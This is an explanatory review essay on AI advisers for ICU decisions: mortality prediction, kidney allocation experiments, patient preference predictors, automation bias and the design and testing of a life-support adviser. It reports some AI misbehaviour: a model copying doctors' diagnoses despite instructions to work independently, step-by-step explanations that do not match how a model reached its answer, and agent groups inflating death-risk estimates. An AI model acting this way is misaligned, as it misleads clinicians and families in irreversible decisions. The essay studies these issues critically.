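*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* compared language models with a conventional machine-learning model trained on outcomes, giving both the same measurements from ICU patients with bleeding in the brain. The conventional model was better at ranking patients by their risk of death. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the language models identified most deaths but made more false predictions of death than the conventional model. Their predictions also varied substantially with the wording of the request, as did the measurements they treated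 as important. A patient's prospects do not depend on how a doctor phrases a question, so at least some of these predictions must have been wrong.

Language models can read doctors' notes, which gives them an advantage over a scoring sheet. *Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit* (2025) compared such models with APACHE II at a single center. The models showed promise when they also received summaries of patients' earlier hospital stays, but their calibration still needed improvement.

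Language models can also explain their answers, although a good explanation is weak evidence of a good forecast. In *ClinicRealm* (2026), five clinicians rated the reasoning of the best-performing language model from 1 to 5. When the model predicted deaths using structured records, it averaged 4.1 for reasoning and completeness and 4.0 for clarity and usefulness, but 3.4 for accuracy and safety. A busy doctor who judges the advice by how complete it sounds would trust it too much. All three ratings were higher when the model read discharge summaries, but staff write those at the end of a stay, so they may contain hints about the outcome.

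A model's caution can also be mistaken for skill. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026) compared a language model with ICU specialists in predicting a loss of blood flow that can follow a brain bleed. The model was less likely than the specialists to give a low risk to patients who later had this complication. But it was also less likely to give a low risk to patients who didn't, and it was no better at distinguishing the two groups. Overestimating the risk of a treatable complication may lead only to some extra monitoring, but the same tendency could lead to an avoidable death when doctors are deciding whether to withdraw a ventilator.

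Letting AI systems reconsider their estimates does not necessarily improve them. *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a September preprint in which a group of AI agents reviewed and updated estimates of the risk of death for patients in two ICU databases. The agents revised their estimates in 84 percent of cases from one database and 56 percent from the other, and the average predicted risk rose by about 8 and 5 percentage points, respectively. Of 761 revisions that crossed the cut-off for predicting death, 757 crossed it upward. The AUC did not clearly improve.

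A general rise in the estimates would barely affect the AUC, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC could miss the change, even as more patients were predicted to die. Yesil's title overstates how certain it is that the higher estimates were worse. He does not give the share of patients who died, and if the first estimates were too low, raising them would have improved calibration. The better reason for suspicion is that the revised answers acknowledged contrary evidence less often, by 22 and 7 percentage points, than answers from a simpler system in which the agents voted.

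In SUPPORT and BioVent, combining doctors' estimates with a score improved predictions because the doctors and the score made different mistakes. AI agents that share the same training and records are likely to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from one of them may add confidence without adding much information.

### Who gets the kidney?

Some decisions about scarce treatment remain difficult even when everyone agrees on the forecasts. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models pairs of invented patients who both needed the only available kidney, then compared the models' choices with those of participants in three earlier studies. The team presented the results at a conference in June 2026, according to the Penn State news release *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026).

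In one experiment, AI models and people chose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When only age or drinking differed, the models usually sided with most people, choosing the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They were less predictable about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku consistently chose the patient with fewer. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across 14 pairs, 17 percent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 percent of the models' answers, depending on the model.

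Another experiment compared how the models and 289 people chose between patients with eight different profiles. People generally gave age priority over drinking, but sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, however unhealthy. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. If a hospital applied either rule literally, the smallest difference in age or drinking would outweigh any difference in health.

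In cases designed to divide opinion, most models often chose a different patient than most people did. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient would later work, and less to time on the waiting list. Other considerations were also less likely to outweigh a patient's record of serious crimes in the models' choices than in people's.

People could also decline to choose by flipping a coin. The models rarely declined, even when the researchers replaced the coin with options such as "both patients deserve the kidney" or a request for more information. Dickerson and colleagues warn that a confident answer may hide reasonable disagreement. That is a fair concern about an adviser, but consistency is not a defect in an allocation rule. It would be odd for a hospital to give 17 percent of kidneys to the "wrong" patient because 17 percent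 of people would have. It matters more which rule the model follows and whether anyone agreed to it.

A rule that matches the public's choices could still be unjust. The participants came mostly from Western, educated and relatively rich populations, and they were not necessarily doctors. Many were willing to give a patient lower priority because he drank, which an official policy might reasonably forbid. Real kidney allocation also depends on medical compatibility and logistics, which the experiments left out. All nine models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and newer models may choose differently.

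Dickerson and colleagues also retrained four smaller models on the choices of 132 people, using 30 pairs from each person and testing the models on the other ten. Retraining raised the share of choices that the best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted correctly from 58 percent to 77 percent. A decision tree, which is a list of branching rules that anyone can read, reached 78 percent, so for a task this narrow the language model had no advantage to make up for being harder to inspect. The retrained models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60 percent of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75 percent of the cases in which the person had flipped one.

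### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

When a patient cannot decide, doctors in many countries ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard, called *substituted judgment*, into the factual question of what the patient would decide if able to, and the moral claim that the decision should follow the answer. A computer could help only with the factual question.

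Relatives find it hard to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that most people leave no written instructions, and that the instructions people do leave often don't cover the situation that arises. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies that put the same hypothetical questions to patients and their relatives, and found that relatives predicted the patients' answers correctly 68 percent of the time. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) adds that relatives often find it very stressful to make such a prediction alone.

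Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and choices in imagined illnesses. A model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would probably want. A 2007 calculation suggested that even a crude rule based on what most people want would predict patients' wishes about as accurately as their relatives do.

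But average accuracy can be a poor guide here. Suppose 75 of 100 patients would refuse a long stay on a ventilator and 25 would want it:

| Who predicts | Right about the 75 who would refuse | Right about the 25 who would continue | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that always predicts refusal | 75 | 0 | 75% |
| Relatives | 51 | 17 | 68% |

The rule is more accurate than the relatives, but following it would end treatment for all 25 people who wanted to live on the ventilator, while following the relatives would end it for eight. A real predictor would use more information than this rule but would still tend to be least reliable for people whose wishes are unusual for their age and background. Anyone testing such a system should report how often it wrongly predicts refusal, as well as its overall accuracy.

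Critics have also argued that data about other people are the wrong basis for such a decision, even if the prediction is accurate. A widow of 80 may want to continue treatment for reasons that most widows of 80 do not share. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes addressing this by training a language model on material from the patient herself, such as her earlier treatment decisions, so that the prediction could reflect her own values.

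This is a good reply when the patient's own writing discusses illness or dependence. But most people rarely write about these things, so the model would have to fill the gaps with patterns from other people's writing, and part of the original objection remains. It would also be hard to tell which parts of a fluent answer came from the patient. Healthy people may also misjudge how they would feel about living with a disability. Relatives and written instructions have the same weakness, but a relative can at least admit to not knowing.

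Researchers can test a personalized predictor by hiding some of a person's known choices and seeing whether the model predicts them. This would show whether it predicts questionnaire answers better than relatives do, but not whether it predicts what the person would want after three weeks in intensive care, since nobody can ask someone in a coma. Earp and colleagues proposed such a predictor but did not report results from a working system, so their paper has no accuracy figure to compare with the relatives' 68 percent.

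*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had already made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported predictors. The other five said they would not use one because they had decided according to what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen. Many interviewees thought relatives should control how treatment decisions are made, and some feared that hospitals would use a predictor to deny expensive care or that it would be biased against minorities.

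Leaving control with relatives would help protect patients from a hospital that wants to save money. But relatives could then ignore the prediction whenever they disagreed with it, which is when it might have protected the patient. Earlier research found strong support for predictors among patients, who may see that risk differently. A patient could state in advance whether her family must follow the prediction or only consider it.

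A mistaken prediction could have a large effect if another system relied on it. In the Amsterdam model, the share of doctors who would withdraw life support rose from 9 to 55 percent when only the answer about acceptable disability changed. If a preference predictor supplied that answer, the doctor would see a figure that looked like her colleagues' judgment but rested mostly on a guess about what the patient wanted.

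### From test cases to real patients

Machine-learning predictions of death already influence care in some places. In Pennsylvania, one system prompted cancer doctors to talk with their patients. The systems described in this section are further from clinical use. Thoral and colleagues do not report that any doctor has used theirs to decide about a real patient. The kidney choices were hypothetical, and the agents that revised their estimates worked from past records. The ICU discharge study followed current patients, but it was observational and compared the models' advice with what doctors decided.

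*Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, a review, describes a study by Nolan and colleagues in which language models recommended treatments for 50 simulated patients who could not decide for themselves. The models received each patient's values in several forms, including free text. Such a test can show whether a recommendation fits the recorded values, but not whether a family under pressure would notice a recommendation that did not.

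*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, a review from June 2026, says that prospective evaluation of language models in ICUs remains limited. A planned randomized trial listed by Syfrah aims to enroll 1,000 patients. A language model will suggest diagnoses and treatments for every patient, but the admitting team will see the suggestions for only one of the two groups. The main outcome is medical errors in the first week, and the researchers will also compare deaths within 90 days. If the groups are equal in size and about a quarter of patients die, the difference in death rates will have a margin of error of around 5 percentage points. The trial had not begun recruiting in May 2026, and it concerns diagnosis and early treatment, not the withdrawal of life support.

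## Designing an AI adviser for decisions about life support

An AI adviser for decisions about life support should give doctors information they lack without making its mistakes hard to reject. In experiments, clinicians rejected most AI advice that was obviously dangerous, but plausible errors misled many of them, and explanations rarely helped them notice these errors. These results favor a system that estimates survival without recommending withdrawal, and that shows its estimate only after the doctor has recorded their own. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations and written cases, so a hospital would still have to study how such a system affects its patients.

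### Catching wrong advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic of these experiments, which took place in a mock ICU in London. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each treated six cases of sepsis, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation and could change the doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six dangerous, with extreme doses of the fluid, the drug or both.

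The doctors would have stopped 83 percent of the dangerous recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92 percent for the dangerous ones, but that figure includes cases where doctors only asked for a second opinion. Even by that count, about six of the 76 dangerous recommendations went unchallenged.

If dangerous advice were rare, most overrides would reject safe advice. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were dangerous, doctors who behaved this way would reject about 42 of those and 276 safe ones. Some of the 276 rejections might reflect reasonable differences of opinion, since there is no agreed best dose in sepsis and the doctors' own first choices varied widely. But a hospital could not take a high override rate as proof that its doctors were catching errors.

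Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
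|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The ICU doctors had chosen a dose before they saw the advice, which may have protected them. An extreme dose is also easy to recognize, whereas the wrong category for a mammogram can look plausible. A false prediction of death would probably be more like the wrong mammogram category, because a patient with a 95 percent risk looks very ill whether or not she is the one in 20 who will survive.

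Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Doctors whose version included deliberate errors in its answers scored significantly lower than those whose version answered correctly, although only about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

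### Explanations persuade more than they warn

A common proposal is for the system to explain its advice so that doctors can spot a bad argument. The London doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was dangerous, but not significantly more at the explanations on it. They also did not go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. The eye-tracking worked for only 19 of the 38 doctors, so it could have missed a modest difference.

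*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports a similar result for blood diseases. When a language model gave a biased answer, doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse on their second attempt, and reading the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are too imprecise to establish the size of the effect.

Explanations had a bigger influence on people without medical training. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university news article, describes a study that Orson Xu and colleagues published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. The tool's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong. Experienced doctors stayed about as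 accurate even when the AI gave a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis, but medical students deferred more.

By those figures, explanations would help laypeople on average if the AI was right more than about 62 percent of the time. That average is a poor guide for life support, because a family that withdraws it after accepting a false prediction of death cannot correct the mistake.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers. A language model can produce a step-by-step argument that does not match how it reached its answer, and that argument can make the model look like an expert who has thought the case through. The paper reports no experiment of its own, but other experiments mostly support its position.

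A doctor may still need more than a bare number. The doctor can check each measurement behind an estimate at the bedside, so a list of those measurements differs from an argument for the estimate. If the list shows a coma score taken under heavy sedation, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust the estimate. The London doctors' behavior suggests that many would not look at the list unless something prompted them to.

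### Deference on moral questions

Most people say they would rather get moral advice from a human than a machine, but this preference is weaker among those who have read advice from both. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave 642 people dilemmas from a newspaper ethics column. Before seeing any advice, 72.6 percent preferred a human adviser. Among those who read advice from both the columnist and GPT-4, 53.2 percent preferred the columnist's when they knew who had written it, and 46.3 percent when they did not. However, people may find advice useful without following it, and the dilemmas in this study were not their own.

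Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested whether advice changed people's choices. Their 165 participants in Russia answered dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Some joined a video call with six actors and answered after four of them had given the same unpopular answer. Others first heard a recorded voice they believed was an AI. The voice had about as much influence as the actors when it added a sentence or two of moral reasoning, and less when it gave only an answer.

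In the group with the actors, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from what participants wrote privately, compared with 2.6 percent in the group that heard the AI's reasons. The reasons may have changed people's minds, while the actors mostly changed what people were willing to say aloud. The paper does not explain its measure of conformity clearly, and the study did not test whether the change lasted. In a military setting, *Robots in the moral loop* found that robot advisers swayed moral choices as much as human advisers did, but that people often returned to their first preference after hearing different advice.

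These experiments do not show how an ICU doctor would respond. Doctors have made life-support decisions before and must face the family afterward, which could make them harder to sway. But while the experienced doctors in Xu's study could check a diagnosis against what they knew, medical knowledge cannot settle whether a 5 percent chance of survival is worth two more weeks on a ventilator. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people were more willing to act on an AI's moral verdict when it fitted their existing beliefs. A doctor already inclined to stop treatment might therefore accept a recommendation to stop without scrutinizing it enough.

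### A probability or a recommendation?

The Riyadh program's coffin symbol was close to an instruction, while SUPPORT gave doctors survival curves that hardly affected treatment. A recommendation is more likely than a survival estimate to change what doctors do, so it can do more good or more harm, depending on whether it is right.

A recommendation to withdraw life support also depends on what chance of survival the patient would think worth pursuing, and a system cannot determine that from the risk of death alone.

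The case for having the adviser make a recommendation is that doctors who see only a probability will apply their own cut-offs, which vary widely. An agreed cut-off would be more consistent. Consistency matters in triage, where patients compete for the same ventilator, but it matters less when there is a bed for everyone and patients want different things.

A system could instead recommend the next step in making the decision, such as meeting the family or looking for written wishes. Doctors in the Pennsylvania cancer trial responded to such requests, and a mistaken request does little harm.

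*Enhancing large language model clinical support information* (2026) describes a newer method in which one model estimates a patient's risk of death and a language model turns the estimate into a full clinical report. A doctor reading the report could find it hard to tell which sentences rest on a tested prediction and which the language model added.

### Before or after the doctor's own estimate?

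Xu's study supports asking for the doctor's judgment before showing the AI's. Even doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially if it came with an explanation.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on the other side. In the study, 70 American doctors were randomized to consult a customized GPT-4 either before or after working through written cases. Doctors scored 75 percent without AI, 82 percent when they consulted it second and 85 percent when they consulted it first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16.

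The AI scored 87 percent by itself and the researchers had not planted any errors, so doctors who leaned toward its answers usually improved. Doctors who answered first may also have been reluctant to change their minds. Doctors have often ranked patients by risk of death at least as well as the older scores have, and combining the two has worked better than either alone. But a doctor who sees "95 percent" before making an estimate may no longer have an independent one to contribute.

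Doctors can also influence the AI. In a study by Everett and colleagues, when the model had seen a doctor's three initial diagnoses, it included all three in its own list in 48 percent of sampled cases, compared with 3 percent when it had not seen them. This happened even though the researchers had told it to analyze the case independently first. A safer design would save the system's estimate before showing it the doctor's. It would also ask the doctor for a probability instead of a decision, because a probability is easier to revise.

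### Uncertainty, missing facts and refusing to answer

Warning doctors when an answer may be unreliable appears to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Some doctors also saw a general warning, which gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and traffic light for each case, based on the average judgment of three other language models. Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

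The trial cannot separate the effects of the two warnings. A green light on a wrong answer could also make matters worse, and language models may share mistakes. When the adviser predicts death, it would be more informative to show how many similar patients had received full treatment and how many of them survived.

When there are too few similar patients, the system should not give a number. To show that survival is below 5 percent, it would need about 60 similar patients with no survivors. Withholding a number has a drawback, because doctors often most want help with the patients who have the fewest precedents. Doctors may also take a missing number as good news, which would have been a mistake with the Riyadh program. The system should therefore explain why it gave no number, and its makers should report how often this happens.

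The system should also state what relevant information it lacks. In SUPPORT, doctors often did not know their patients' wishes, and a triage officer with only a data sheet could miss a disability that distorted a coma score. Specific questions, such as who reported the patient's wishes and when, would work better than a standard disclaimer because they require an answer, while a disclaimer would be easy to ignore.

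### Records, second reviews and challenges

A hospital that logged only overrides would miss unrecorded changes in care like those in the British head injury study. It would also make agreeing easier, since only doctors who disagreed would have to explain themselves. The hospital could remove that incentive by recording the doctor's first estimate, the system's output, the final decision and the reasons in every case. Some doctors would still write the same phrase each time, and others might fear that a lawyer would use the record against them.

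A second review before withdrawal could catch errors the first doctor missed. If each of two doctors overlooked 17 percent of dangerous recommendations, as in London, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would overlook about 3 percent. But doctors who see the same misleading prediction will make related mistakes, so the second should examine the patient before seeing either the prediction or the first doctor's opinion.

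If doctors could choose whether to seek a review, many cases would go unreviewed. Junior doctors in London asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, but senior doctors, who usually decide about life support, asked in only 28 percent. When the nurse urged doctors to let dangerous advice through, two junior doctors gave in to the pressure.

Families should be able to challenge more than the calculation of the score, which was all that some pandemic policies allowed at first. They should be able to correct facts, ask whether the prediction changed the plan and get an opinion from a doctor outside the team. Treatment should normally continue while a challenge is reviewed. Explanations strongly swayed laypeople in Xu's study, so a doctor should present the prediction instead of leaving that to fluent text from the system. Confident families would probably use this process more than others,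 so the hospital should offer it to every family.

### One patient, two designs

In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old woman with pneumonia and failing kidneys has spent nine days on a ventilator. A model estimates her risk of death at 95 percent. Before seeing that figure, her doctor would have said 80 percent.

| | Design A: an alert | Design B: a consultation |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor** | A red banner reads "95% risk of death: consider withdrawal." One click accepts it, and rejecting it requires a written reason. | The doctor enters 80%. The system then shows 95%, based on 60 similar patients who received full treatment, of whom three survived. It notes that it has no record of her wishes or of this morning's better oxygen level. |
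| **Family** | The doctor says that she is almost certain to die. Nobody mentions the model. | The doctor says that perhaps one in ten or one in 20 patients like her survives, explains what the model left out and asks what she would want. A second doctor examines her, and the family can request an outside opinion. |
| **Later reviewer** | The log shows an accepted alert and a death, which counts as a correct prediction. | The record shows both estimates, the missing facts, the family's account of her wishes, the second opinion and the treatment she received. |

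With three survivors among 60 patients, the true survival rate could plausibly be between 1 and 14 percent. The doctor's estimate also matters. Averaging the two estimates of the risk of death, 80 and 95 percent, on the log-odds scale that APACHE uses gives about 90 percent. If the estimates rested on entirely separate evidence, together they would imply a risk above 99 percent in a unit where a third of patients die. But both are based mostly on the same test results, which is why *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* (2026) warns against treating agreement between a clinician and a language model as independent confirmation.

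She will probably die under either design. Design B gives her a better chance if she is one of the exceptions, and it lets a reviewer see whether the decision was based on the forecast, her wishes or both.

### The case against friction

All these safeguards take time, and most patients with a 95 percent risk of death are dying. A two-day delay for 100 of them would mean about 190 more days on life support in total for the 95 who would die anyway. Some patients would gladly accept the delay for a chance of being among the five survivors, but others would be in distress and unable to say so.

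Caution about an AI's advice also leaves doctors relying on their own judgment, which may be biased. Doctors' forecasts for the same patient vary widely, and units differ widely in how readily they limit treatment. In Everett's trial, doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone. If a model clearly predicted survival better than doctors did, encouraging them to resist it would preserve their mistakes.

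These are good reasons to limit the safeguards but not to drop them, because a wrongful withdrawal, unlike a delay, is irreversible. The second review could have a 24-hour deadline. Doctors need not wait for it before relieving pain or talking with the family, and they should not wait for it before honoring a patient's clear refusal of treatment. Hospitals could also require doctors to give a reason for continuing life support, as in the North Carolina prompt, where doctors were asked why they had not offered comfort care. The review could be shorter where strong evidence supports a prediction, as with two or more warning signs after cardiac arrest.

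### Testing the system on patients

Before a trial, a hospital can check what the system writes. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist of 21 items under six headings: integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness. Several items suit a life-support adviser, including whether the text states uncertainty, weighs benefits against harms and covers the patient's values, and Design A's banner would do badly on all three of these.

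The framework rates the text of a report, not what clinicians do after reading it. Reports could score well even if only 80 percent of the patients given a 95 percent risk of death die, because a rater who sees one case at a time cannot check calibration. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not linked the ratings to patients' outcomes. No patients or relatives took part, and 36 of the 58 panelists came from Taiwan. The panel also dropped an item on alternative options, partly because it overlapped with other items. For a patient on a ventilator, an alternative such as a one-week trial of treatment may be the most important part of the advice.

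The next steps are to run the system with its predictions hidden and then to introduce it in a randomized trial. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, note that the clinical effect of such systems remains uncertain because most studies develop models instead of testing them in practice. Randomizing whole units would prevent a doctor from applying what she learned from one patient's prediction to a patient in the control group.

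Units can also start using the system at different times, in random order, as they did in *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients*. That trial's measure of length of stay was well designed. A system that hastened deaths would shorten the average stay and look efficient, so the researchers counted each death as one of the longest stays, then repeated the analysis with deaths counted as short stays to see whether the choice mattered. With a staged introduction, however, anything else that changes over the same months, such as a pandemic, can be mistaken for an effect of the system.

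The trial should measure survival and disability after several months, and time on life support before death. It should also compare the ventilation, dialysis and monitoring that patients received at each level of predicted risk, because care can change without an order to limit treatment. Harm to the sickest patients would be hard to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in survival from 5 to 3 percent, a trial would need about 1,500 such patients in each group, and more if it randomized whole units.

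Researchers should check false predictions of death separately by race, age and disability, using patients who received full treatment. Results for small groups will be very uncertain. Even if all 20 high-risk patients in a group died, the true survival rate for such patients could still be about 15 percent.

Once the system is in use, accuracy alone is a poor test of it, because a prediction of death can lead doctors to withdraw life support and so make the prediction come true. A hospital could keep withholding predictions from a random share of units, so that it always has a comparison. It should also save each output and the version of the model that produced it. Everett and colleagues found that their system could give different diagnoses for the same case, so a reviewer who reran a patient's data later might not see what the doctor saw.
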